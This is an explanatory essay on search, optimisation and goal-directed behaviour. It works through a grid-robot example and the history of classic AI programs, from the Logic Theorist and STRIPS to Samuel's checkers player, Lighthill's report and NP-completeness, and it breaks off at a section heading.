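# How search and optimisation produce goal-directed behaviour, and how pruning and local improvement shape what they find

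## Search, objectives and goal-directed behaviour: the basic ideas

In computer science, search means looking for a solution by producing candidates and testing them. A route planner tries roads, a chess program tries moves, and a theorem prover tries proof steps. Optimisation is similar, but the program uses a numerical score instead of a yes-or-no test and looks for the candidate with the highest or lowest score. Artificial intelligence has relied on both since the 1950s. Training a neural network is a form of optimisation in which a procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce a measure of its error.

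Systems built on search and optimisation tend to look purposeful. Much of the reason is simple: a procedure that keeps only what passes a test will produce things that pass it. The rest is harder to explain, because no practical search examines every candidate, and the candidates it skips affect what it finds. A case small enough to check by hand shows both parts of the explanation.

### A robot on a grid

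A robot moves on a grid of five columns and five rows, one square at a time, either up, down, left or right. Each square is labelled (column, row), with (1,1) at the bottom left. A wall fills (3,2), (3,3) and (3,4), leaving a gap above it at (3,5) and another below it at (3,1). The robot starts at (1,4) and has to reach (5,4), on the other side of the wall.

The candidates here are routes, and the search space is the set of all routes out of the starting square. A generator produces new candidates, here by adding one move to an existing route. The goal test checks whether a route ends on (5,4). Newell and Simon (1976) explained in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible ones, and that solving it means generating something that passes the test.

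Breadth-first search is about the simplest way to run the generator. The program examines every route of one move, then every route of two moves, and so on. It drops any route that leads to a square it has already reached. The grid has 22 open squares, so the program never keeps more than 22 routes. Suppose it tries the moves in the order up, right, down, left. The first route to pass the test then goes up once, right four times and down once, passing over the top of the wall in six moves. No shorter route exists, because the program would have found it earlier.

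If we move the goal to (5,1), the same program returns a seven-move route through the lower gap. If we return the goal to its original square and block the upper gap, it returns a ten-move route, again through the lower gap. If we block both gaps, it runs out of candidates after ten squares and reports that there is no route.

By contrast, a robot that simply follows the list "up, right, right, right, right, down" walks to (5,4) even when the goal is at (5,1), stopping three squares short. If the upper gap is blocked, it moves up, then right once, bumps into the obstacle three times, steps down, and finishes one square from where it started.

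The search program generates candidates x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, in that order. Let T(x) = 1 when candidate x passes the test. The program outputs xₖ, where k is the smallest number for which T(xₖ) = 1, so a different test generally produces a different output. A new obstacle removes some candidates from the sequence, and the program outputs the first remaining one that passes. The stored list is a constant, so it stays the same when the goal changes or a wall is added.

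The formula also includes the order of generation. If the robot starts at (1,3) and the goal is at (5,3), each gap offers a route of eight moves. A generator that tries "up" before "down" sends the robot along the upper route. The cause is the order in which the programmer listed the four moves, though an onlooker might think the robot prefers the upper side. Newell and Simon thought that a system with limited resources shows intelligence to the extent that it generates real solutions early in its sequence.

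One way to improve the order is to use a heuristic, which is a fallible estimate or rule about which candidates to look at first, or at all. For the grid, a heuristic could be the distance to the goal ignoring the wall, |5 − column| + |4 − row|. At the start this gives 4, though the actual distance is 6. A programmer could also make this estimate the objective, meaning a score to lower, and have the robot step only to squares that lower it. The robot moves right to (2,4) and its score drops from 4 to 3. The wall now blocks the square ahead and the other three neighbouring squares all score 4, so the robot stays there permanently. It has reached a local optimum, a candidate better than all its neighbours though not the best overall. Breadth-first search gets past the wall because it also examines routes that start by leading away from the goal.

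### What counts as goal-directed

The psychologist William James described nearly the same trap in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they stay pressed against the card and never go round it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he soon climbs it or finds another way. James wrote that with the lover "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be ..."

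As a working definition, behaviour is goal-directed if it changes when the goal changes and still tends to reach the goal when someone puts obstacles in the way. James went further and made the pursuit of ends by a choice of means his criterion for the presence of mind. A few dozen lines of code can now meet the working definition, which seems a good reason to keep it and drop the inference to a mind. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a related causal definition, on which agents are, roughly, systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they act, if their actions affected the world differently. If we rewired the robot so that "up" moved it down and told both programs, only the one that searches would produce a new list.

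Researchers can apply such changes to systems whose workings they cannot read directly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move one step at a time to a goal square in a walled grid drawn in text. They rotated, mirrored and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance, so the model was not relying on a habit that suited only one layout. But it was distracted by a key that had no door to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves led towards it.

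The model's share of optimal moves also fell as the grids grew, from 97.3% on 7 by 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 by 15 ones. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a system missed a goal because it was pursuing something else or because it was bad at mazes. To separate these explanations, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the model's own map of the grid, including its position, the walls and the goal, from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Some of those matches must be luck, since one or two of the four moves are often right on any map. Still, the figure suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map and not from a different goal.

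The main rival to the working definition comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *True Believers* (1981) describes a strategy of prediction called the intentional stance, in which an observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to look for inside it. Someone who assumes that the robot wants to reach (5,4) and that it knows about the wall can predict a six-move detour without seeing the code. Dennett excludes a lectern, even though one can say that it wants to stay where it is, because the stance yields no prediction about it that we did not already have.

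Dennett argued that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter, so goals do not exist only in the eye of the beholder. In his example, Martians who could predict every particle in a stockbroker's body would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless different finger movements would have placed the same order. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, added a condition that seems right for simple machines. He held that the stance is worth adopting towards an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different cues, if a physiological account would find nothing that unites those behaviours. A thermostat does not meet this condition, because describing its one mechanism covers everything it does.

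In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a measure of how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it optimises a given score. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reply that no such number measures an objective property of the system. They give the example of a mouse that goes to some cheese in a grid. The mouse might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not still go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. Its path in the original grid is consistent with all of these possibilities.

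The objection is weak for the breadth-first program, because anyone can read the test in the file, but serious for a trained network, where no line of code contains the test. I don't think it defeats the working definition, which was never meant to give a complete list of a system's goals.

The test applies to a specific goal and set of changes. A system can pass for one set of changes and fail for another, as the language model did when it encountered the key.

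### Selection and control

The grid program compares many routes, but the robot walks only one. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* generalises this difference. A selection process can try any candidate in the space, get a score for it, and try again. Earlier trials do not restrict later ones, and only the final output matters. A control process gets only one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to correct its course in flight, and each correction changes what it can do next. A thermostat is a simpler example, which switches the boiler on or off by comparing the temperature with the setting, without comparing possible outcomes.

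The distinction affects what we can measure. Exactly four of the 4⁶ = 4,096 possible lists of six moves take the robot from (1,4) to (5,4), so we know how small a target the search hit. A missile flies only once, so to say how improbable its hit was, someone has to decide what else it might have done. Demski points out that this choice is partly subjective.

An older tradition explained purpose through control alone. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that purposeful behaviour needs negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct errors. A target-seeking torpedo heads for a final condition, whereas a clock runs in an orderly way without one. They also distinguished feedback that involves prediction, as when a cat runs to where a mouse is going to be, from feedback that does not, as when an amoeba follows a source wherever it is now.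 Feedback can fail when a machine overshoots and then overcorrects, swinging more and more widely until it misses the target.

Most capable systems combine the two. A chess program is a controller because it cannot take back a move in a real game, but it chooses each move by comparing many possible moves. The robot also needs both. If someone blocks the upper gap after it has set off, the route it computed at the start is no more useful than a stored list, and it will hit the obstacle just as the simpler robot would. To recover, it has to sense the obstacle, correct its map and search again from its current position.

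*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, a reply to *Selection vs Control*, draws the line between comparing things in a model and comparing things in the world. Suppose someone wants the heaviest rock in a pile, excluding any heavier than a reference weight. They could carry the rocks to a balance one by one and keep the best so far, or they could weigh them all, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same procedure on the numbers. The spreadsheet takes more work at first and adds sources of error, such as a badly calibrated scale, but it can be used to answer other questions later. Similarly, the robot can use one map for every possible goal square. The robot that only reduces its distance to the goal needs no map, but it gets stuck against the wall.

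### The two places of search

Suppose a programmer found the stored list of moves by generating all 4,096 lists, running each one and keeping one of the four that worked. An onlooker would see the robot walk round the wall, as it does under the breadth-first program, but the search took place earlier, while someone was building the robot.

The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes behaviour that some process selected for its outcome from behaviour guided by predictions of the outcome. Bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic are an example of the first, and a hacker looking for a way into a secure system is an example of the second. Someone who confuses the two may expect selected behaviour to keep working in new conditions, where it often fails, as the list does when the goal moves. They may also assume that selected behaviour involves an intention to bring about the result, which it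 need not, or underrate how much computation went into it, because that computation is no longer visible.

The boundary is not sharp. One commenter on the essay doubted that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks by small downhill steps, is selection, because it has no population of competing candidates. Another replied that it selects among the possible local steps. Enough selected behaviour can also look predictive. There are 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, ways to place walls in a 5 by 5 grid, and a table that stored a route for every layout, start and goal would satisfy the working definition without searching as it ran.

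Search can therefore happen in the process that builds a system, in the system as it acts, or in both. The cat involves both, since natural selection built it and it searches when it predicts what the mouse will do. The bottle cap was optimised by its designers but does no searching itself. Training is a search that builds a network. If the trained network also searches as it acts, researchers call it a learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimiser".

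When a builder searches for a program that itself searches, each search has its own test, and the two tests can differ. For example, the builder might choose among programs that each contain a breadth-first search, and keep any that brings the robot from (1,4) to (5,4). The goal square has a painted mark. One program tests for the mark, another for the coordinates (5,4), and a third for the last column of the row where the robot started. All three produce the same six moves, so the builder keeps them all. Then someone moves the mark to (5,1) and starts the robot at (1,2). The program that tests for the mark takes the robot to (5,1), the one that tests for coordinates takes it to (5,4), and the one that tests for the last column of the starting row takes it to (5,2).

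## Reasoning, planning and learning described as search, 1955 to 1982

Between 1955 and 1982, researchers wrote programs that proved theorems, planned series of actions and learned concepts from examples, all by generating candidates and testing them. These tasks are less obviously kinds of search than finding a way round a wall is. Two of the researchers, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, came to think that both machines and people solve problems through this kind of search.

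### Reasoning: the Logic Theorist

Newell and Simon conceived the Logic Theorist in December 1955, according to the National Academies Press memoir *Allen Newell*, and developed it with Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation. Its task was to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from a few logical axioms. The theorems were elementary, containing only letters, which stand for statements, and words such as "not", "or" and "implies".

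The Logic Theorist searched for a proof by working backwards from the theorem. A program could also work forwards, applying the rules of logic to the axioms and then to each result until it reached the theorem, but most of what it produced along the way would be true and useless. The Logic Theorist first checked whether it could turn a known formula into the theorem by substituting other expressions for the letters. If it couldn't, it looked for a known formula of the form "A implies the theorem", so that it only had to prove A. When the theorem itself had the form "A implies C", the program could also look for a known "A implies B", which left only "B implies C" to prove. Whatever remained to be proved became a subgoal, and the program applied the same methods to it. The candidates were therefore chains of subgoals leading back from the theorem, and a chain passed the test when it ended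 in something already known.

Suppose the theorem is "p implies p". *Principia* has an axiom that p implies (q or p), which leaves "(q or p) implies p" as the subgoal. Another axiom, "(p or p) implies p", proves the subgoal if we take q to be p. Read forwards, the proof is that p implies (p or p), which implies p.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia* and found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85 (*Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*). The goal test did not require a proof to resemble Whitehead and Russell's, so the search could return one that the program's designers had not thought of. *Empirical Explorations with the Logic Theory Machine* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1957) attributes most of the 14 failures to limits of time and memory.

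### Planning: means-ends analysis

The General Problem Solver, or GPS, followed in about 1957. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to separate the method of problem solving from the details of any one subject, and they took many of their ideas from recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved problems. In their method, called means-ends analysis, the program compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference, and chooses an action that would reduce it. If the program cannot yet perform that action, it makes the action's preconditions a subgoal and applies the same method to them.

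In one logic problem, GPS had to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". R was on the wrong side, so the program swapped the two halves. The left half now contained "implies" where the goal had "or". GPS considered a rule that converts between "or" and "and", but using it required first removing "implies", the difference the program was already trying to remove. The trace in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* shows that it rejected this subgoal as no easier than the earlier one. It then found a rule that turned "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q", and a final swap gave "Q or P". Rejecting such subgoals stops the program from looping, but it could also rule out a problem's only solution if that solution passes through a subgoal that looks harder than the original.

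*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a program that used means-ends analysis to plan for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The program stores a model of the world as a list of facts in formal logic. Each action has a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. For example, the robot can push a box from one place to another only if they start in the same place. The action deletes their old positions from the model and adds the new ones.

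In their worked example, the robot is at a, and boxes 1, 2 and 3 are at b, c and d. The goal is to have all three boxes in the same place. STRIPS first tries to prove that the goal already follows from the facts. The proof fails, and the program uses the unfinished proof as the difference between the current state and the goal. If the meeting place is b, box 1 is already there, but boxes 2 and 3 are not.

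Pushing box 2 to b would help, but the robot must first be at c, so being at c becomes the subgoal. The robot can go there from where it is. STRIPS applies both actions to its model and compares the result with the original goal. Only box 3 is still out of place. The robot must be at d to push it to b, so STRIPS adds a trip to d and then the push.

| Action in the plan | Robot | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
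|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | a | b | c | d |
| Go from a to c | c | b | c | d |
| Push box 2 from c to b | b | b | b | d |
| Go from b to d | d | b | b | d |
| Push box 3 from d to b | b | b | b | b |

If every action moves the robot from one of the four places to another, there are 729 possible sequences of four actions, and only six of them bring the boxes together. STRIPS can ignore most of the others because it considers only actions that would help complete the proof. The goal does not specify b, and gathering the boxes at c or d would also take four actions. The program gathers them at b because of the order in which it tried the possibilities, just as the order of moves sent the grid robot over the top of the wall.

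In another task, the robot had to turn on a light switch too high for it to reach. STRIPS produced a plan in which the robot goes to a box, climbs onto it, climbs off again, pushes it to the switch, climbs back on and turns on the light. The first climb achieves nothing. Fikes and Nilsson explained that their heuristics made the search largely depth-first, meaning that it tended to follow one line of subgoals to its end before trying others. The action of turning on the light requires the robot to be on a box and the box to be next to the switch. The wasted climb is what we would expect if the program dealt with those requirements in that order. An onlooker might suppose that the robot was testing whether the box would hold it. (The real robot could not climb boxes at all.)

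The search was otherwise narrow. For the light-switch task, STRIPS generated 21 nodes, or intermediate problems, and 13 of them were on the path to the solution. For a more realistic version of the three-box task, it generated nine nodes, all on the path to the solution.

Part of this efficiency came from an assumption about what actions leave unchanged. An earlier planner by Cordell Green treated the whole problem as one long proof, and it needed a separate axiom to establish, for instance, that boxes stay put when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) called this the frame problem in *STRIPS*, an earlier technical note. Their solution was to list only what an action changes and assume that everything else stays the same. This avoids a great many proofs, but the model becomes wrong as soon as someone else moves a box.

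### Learning: Samuel's checkers player and Mitchell's hypotheses

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that the program could learn to play better than he could in 8 to 10 hours of machine play. He gave it the rules, a "sense of direction" and a list of features of a position that might matter, but didn't specify how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad.

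Samuel's program used search both to choose moves and to learn. During a game it looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked back to the current position on the assumption that each player would choose the best move available. The score was a weighted sum, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ, in which each f measured one feature of the position, such as the difference in pieces, and each w was that feature's weight. The program learned by searching for good weights. One version adjusted its weights after every move while playing a second version whose weights stayed fixed. If the learning version won, the second version copied its weights. If it did not, the program made an arbitrary change to the learning version's weights, which can free a search from a local optimum, and continued.

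The adjustments were meant to bring a position's score closer to the score the program obtained by looking ahead from it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (1998) that a formula giving every position the same score would meet this aim perfectly but be useless for choosing moves. Samuel tried to keep the program from settling on such a formula by giving the difference in pieces a large weight that the program could not change.

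Samuel gave his program a "sense of direction" because a program that scores several winning lines alike has nothing pushing it to finish the game. He slightly reduced the value of a position for each move it lay in the future. This small change to the objective made the program choose a quick win over a slow one and a slow loss over a quick one, which would look like determination to a human opponent.

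Samuel also had the program store about 53,000 positions with their scores. When one came up again during look-ahead, its stored score in effect extended the search. This helped most in the opening and the endgame, while adjusting the weights produced better play in the middle of the game. Good amateurs called the program with adjusted weights "tricky but beatable". By the time of Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), the program searched much deeper and played much better, but it still could not outplay checkers masters.

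In *Generalization as Search* (1982), Tom Mitchell described learning from examples as a search through hypotheses about which things belong to a category. A hypothesis fits the data if it includes every positive example and excludes every negative one. Mitchell called the set of all such hypotheses the version space.

For example, suppose that every object is large or small, red or blue, and a circle or a square. For each property, a hypothesis either specifies a value or leaves it open, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 hypotheses. The first example, a large red circle, belongs to the category. Eight hypotheses include it, from "large red circle" up to "anything". The second example, a small blue circle, does not belong, which rules out "anything" and "any circle" and leaves six hypotheses. The third example, a large blue square, belongs, and the only remaining hypothesis that includes it is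 "anything large".

Mitchell's method keeps only the most specific and the most general hypotheses that fit the examples so far, since every hypothesis between them also fits. After the second example, the most specific was "large red circle", and the most general were "anything large" and "anything red". The third example eliminated "anything red" and widened the most specific hypothesis to "anything large".

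If learning had stopped after two examples, a program that kept only one hypothesis might have settled on either "anything large" or "anything red", depending on the order in which it generated them. Both fit the data, but only the first includes a large blue square. Similarly, the three grid programs in the previous section behaved identically until someone moved the painted mark.

The language for stating hypotheses also rules out candidates before any data arrive. Eight possible objects give 2⁸ = 256 possible categories, including some, such as "red or square", that are not among the 27 hypotheses. If all 256 were allowed, 32 would fit the three examples, and each of the five unseen objects would belong to exactly 16 of those 32. The data alone would then give no reason to predict that a new object is in the category or outside it. Mitchell had argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning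 Generalizations* (1980) that a learner can go beyond its examples only if it has some bias of this kind. The bias can also exclude the right answer, so if the true category were "red or square", this learner would not find it from any number of examples.

### The heuristic search hypothesis

Newell and Simon drew the heuristic search hypothesis from this kind of work in their Turing lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. It holds that a symbol system, such as a computer or a person, solves problems by generating symbol structures and progressively modifying them until one is a solution. Symbol structures are patterns, such as formulas or descriptions of a chessboard, that can stand for other things. Newell and Simon presented the hypothesis as an empirical generalisation, not a theorem.

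Newell and Simon's account of a problem as a test plus a generator also answers a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks how Socrates can look for something he does not know, and how he would recognise it if he found it. On their account, Socrates needs a test for the answer but not yet a way to produce it. In chess, for example, it is easy to check whether a position is checkmate, but nobody had a generator that produced only winning moves.

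Whether a generator is good depends on the problem as well as the system. If solutions were scattered at random through the search space, no system could search more intelligently than another, though one might be luckier (the no-free-lunch theorems later formalised a related point). For a generator to do better than chance, the space must contain some order, the system must be able to detect it, and the generator must act differently depending on what the system detects.

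Newell and Simon illustrated this with the equation AX + B = CX + D, of which 7x + 3 = 4x + 18 is an example. A crude generator might substitute 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on into the equation, and would reach the answer, 5, on its tenth attempt. If the 18 were an 8, the answer would be 5/3 and the generator would run for ever, because it tries only whole numbers. A better generator compares the equation with the form that a solution must have, "x = a number". The 4x on the right doesn't fit that form, so the generator subtracts 4x from both sides, leaving 3x + 3 = 18. It then subtracts 3 from both sides to get 3x = 15, and divides by 3 to get x = 5.

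This generator uses means-ends analysis, but it never has to choose between branches or go back. It makes only changes that preserve the solution, each selected to remove a difference from the required form. The generator in effect performs part of the test. Newell and Simon still counted this as search, with a branching factor of one.

Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search a system does is not a measure of its intelligence. A problem is hard if solving it without the right knowledge would take a great deal of search. The number of branches usually grows exponentially with depth. Chess programs of the time might examine a million branches, whereas grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon attributed much of a master's skill to recognition, estimating that a master knows something like 50,000 patterns and the moves they suggest. They thought brute force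 was unlikely to produce good chess, but later machines proved them wrong.

Sometimes a better description of the problem removes the need for search. A program could try every arrangement of 31 dominoes to see whether they can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so no arrangement can work. Newell and Simon admitted that this may only move the search from arrangements of dominoes to ways of describing the board, and nobody knew much about how to search among those.

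They acknowledged that the evidence for the hypothesis was mixed and that few programs had reached professional level. They named Samuel's program among the exceptions, although Samuel himself rated it lower.

### The objection from skilled action

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that this approach misdescribed skill. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that a good chess player first sees where the promising part of the board is and only then counts out moves, and that this seeing is not a rapid count of alternatives. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later offered some evidence in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They had the international master Julio Kaplan play chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The result comes from one player and cannot exclude search outside awareness,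 but it suggests that strong play needs little deliberate calculation.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, raised a similar objection and built robots to support it. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that a robot can act sensibly without a central model of the world or a planner, because it can keep looking at the world. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) describes Herbert, a robot that wandered round offices collecting empty drink cans. One part of Herbert steered it until it stood in front of a can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to reach when it sensed that the wheels had stopped. Herbert had no plan for fetching a can, and no stored model that would go out of date if someone moved a can.

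Newell and Simon had already accepted part of Dreyfus's case. They held that a system with enough knowledge goes directly to its goal and searches when its knowledge runs out, so an expert who acts without searching does not contradict them. But if recognition at a glance and algebra without alternatives both count as search, the hypothesis becomes hard to refute. Alonso Vera and Simon replied to Brooks in a similar way in *Situated Action* (1993), arguing that robots like Herbert do use symbols because signals inside them stand for things outside. That may be a fair definition, but it loses much of what made the original claim interesting, since Herbert does not generate and modify candidate plans.

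A stronger reply is that reacting to what is currently in view is not enough when the route to a goal first leads away from it. Better sensors would not have freed the grid robot stuck against the wall. Designers can add a rule for following walls, but they must then foresee each such trap or find a learning process that handles them.

Dreyfus and Brooks seem right that purposeful behaviour does not always require search at the moment of action. Herbert meets part of the working definition of goal-directedness, since it will go to a can wherever someone puts it. But to make it gather the cans in one room instead, its owner would have to have it redesigned, whereas a STRIPS user would only need to type in a new goal.

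## Why exhaustive search fails: the combinatorial explosion

The grid robot had 4,096 possible lists of six moves, and a computer can try them all in an instant. There are about 16.8 million lists of 12 moves, and about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ lists of 30. A machine that checks a billion billion (10¹⁸) candidates a second would finish the 30-move lists in just over a second, but it would need two weeks for the 40-move lists and about 40,000 years for the 50-move ones. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion.

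### How a search tree grows

Suppose a program has b options at each step. After one step it can be in b situations, after two steps in b × b, and after d steps in bᵈ. If we draw the situations as a tree, the last bᵈ are its leaves, and b is its branching factor. The whole tree, including the starting point, has 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1) nodes, and most of them are in the last layer. With 30 options at each step, going one step deeper takes about 29 times as much work as the whole search up to that point.

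Breadth-first search avoided this on the grid by keeping only one route to each square. Dropping repeats helps less when a program must track more things. In the STRIPS box problem, the robot and the three boxes could each be in any of four places, which gives 4⁴ = 256 arrangements. With 30 boxes there would be 4³¹, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸.

### Chess and Go

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the size of an exhaustive search in chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). In principle, a machine could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end, labelling each as a win, loss or draw, and working backwards to find the best first move.

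Shannon assumed that a player typically has 30 legal moves. One move by each player then gives 900 possibilities, which he rounded to 10³. A typical game lasts about 40 moves by each player, so there are about (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He thought this estimate was conservative, because players usually resign before checkmate, whereas the machine would have to calculate to the end. He wrote that a machine examining one line per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, but his own figures give about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. The imaginary machine above would still need about 3 × 10⁹⁴ years.

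The table shows how far that machine would get with exactly 30 options at every step. Depth counts each player's moves separately.

| Depth | Lines of play | Time at 10¹⁸ lines a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 × 10¹⁴ | under a millisecond |
| 15 | 1.4 × 10²² | 4 hours |
| 20 | 3.5 × 10²⁹ | 11,000 years |
| 25 | 8.5 × 10³⁶ | 270 billion years |
| 80 | 1.5 × 10¹¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁹² years |

Shannon also considered a dictionary that gives the right move for every position. He estimated that there are roughly 10⁴³ positions, using a formula for the ways of arranging all 32 pieces on the board. This is far smaller than 10¹²⁰ because many lines of play lead to the same position. Even so, the machine would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to go through them, which is more than 20 million times the age of the universe.

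Go is even harder to search exhaustively. Its board has 361 points, and the usual rough estimates are 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game. That gives 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰, lines of play.

Faster hardware deepens the search surprisingly little. With b options at each step, a machine that has time to examine N lines reaches a depth of d = log N / log b, because bᵈ = N. A machine k times faster searches log k / log b steps deeper, whatever depth the first one reached. A thousandfold speed-up therefore adds 2.03 steps with 30 options, 1.94 with 35 (a common later estimate for chess) and 1.25 in Go. If computers doubled in speed every two years, it would take about 20 years for a chess program to look ahead by one more move for each player.

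Reducing the branching factor helps much more. If a program had to consider only five or six moves at each step instead of 30, it could look about twice as far ahead for the same work. In the best case, alpha-beta pruning nearly achieves this by skipping branches that cannot affect the choice of move.

### Lighthill's charge against AI

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), which the council published in 1973, he wrote that most researchers were disappointed with the results of the previous 25 years. As a mathematician, he singled out one general cause of the disappointment, the failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion.

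Lighthill was thinking of programs that combine items from a store of knowledge. There are 161,700 ways to choose three facts from 100 and about 166 million ways to choose three from 1,000, so ten times the knowledge gives about a thousand times as many combinations to try. He wrote that in theorem proving the combinatorial explosion had rapidly cancelled the gains from more powerful computers. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs, and masters beat them easily.

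Lighthill found that programs did well only when their designers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about the subject. One success was heuristic DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments. In chess, people had written the formula for scoring positions, and in his view the computer contributed only speed and reliability. He thought a general-purpose problem solver was as remote as ever.

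The BBC filmed a debate on the report at the Royal Institution in London in June 1973, according to AIAI's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (2017). Lighthill argued for the claim in the programme's title, *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. The other speakers were John McCarthy of Stanford, Donald Michie of Edinburgh and the psychologist Richard Gregory.

McCarthy's notes for the event, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), define AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms, apart from their applications and from how people or animals realise them. Lighthill had divided research into practical automation, the study of the nervous system, and robot building as a bridge between the two. McCarthy objected that Lighthill had not even recognised the study of intellectual mechanisms as an idea to refute, so it was unsurprising that he saw no point in experiments on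 them. Michie had argued similarly that February in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), describing AI's scientific goal as a systematic theory of intelligent processes wherever they occur.

These replies defend AI as a subject, but they don't answer the charge about the explosion. A more direct answer is that researchers had known about the explosion from the start. Shannon had done his calculation 22 years before Lighthill's report, and Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the Logic Theorist heuristics because it could not try everything. Lighthill was right that general methods scale badly without knowledge of the subject. The weak step in his argument was assuming that people must supply the knowledge that guides a search. Samuel's checkers program had already found many of its own weights through play, and later programs learned far more of their guidance this way. But Lighthill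 was right about the near future, since nobody in the 20th century built the kind of general problem solver he doubted.

### Quick to check, slow to find

A problem with a huge search space can still be easy. In the game of Nim, players take turns to remove matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. The number of possible games grows explosively with the size of the piles, but Shannon pointed out that a simple rule makes search unnecessary. The player writes the size of each pile in binary, one below another. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 3, 5 and 7 are 011, 101 and 111, so only the right-hand column has an odd number of ones. Taking one match from any pile makes that number even and leaves the opponent in a losing position.

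For many other problems, nobody has found such a shortcut. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A program can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but finding such a group is much harder. Even among a million users there are more than 10¹¹⁸⁵ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

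Computer scientists usually count a method as quick if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve quickly in this sense. NP is the class of problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution. Everything in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question asks whether the two classes are the same. (Choosing a chess move is a different kind of problem, because even to check that a move wins, one has to consider every reply.)

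In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The problem is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to "true" or "false". With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings. Cook showed how to translate any problem in NP quickly into a formula that can be made true exactly when the original problem has a solution.

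Map colouring is a simple example of such a translation. Suppose we want to colour a map with red, green and blue so that no two neighbours match. We give each country three variables, meaning "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue". For each country, one part of the formula requires at least one of these variables to be true. For each border, three more parts forbid the two neighbours from both being red, both green or both blue. A map of 50 countries becomes a formula with 150 variables, and any choice of values that makes the formula true gives a valid colouring.

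A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in this way. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems are NP-complete, and researchers have since found tens of thousands more. A quick method for any one of them would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

### P versus NP in late 2026

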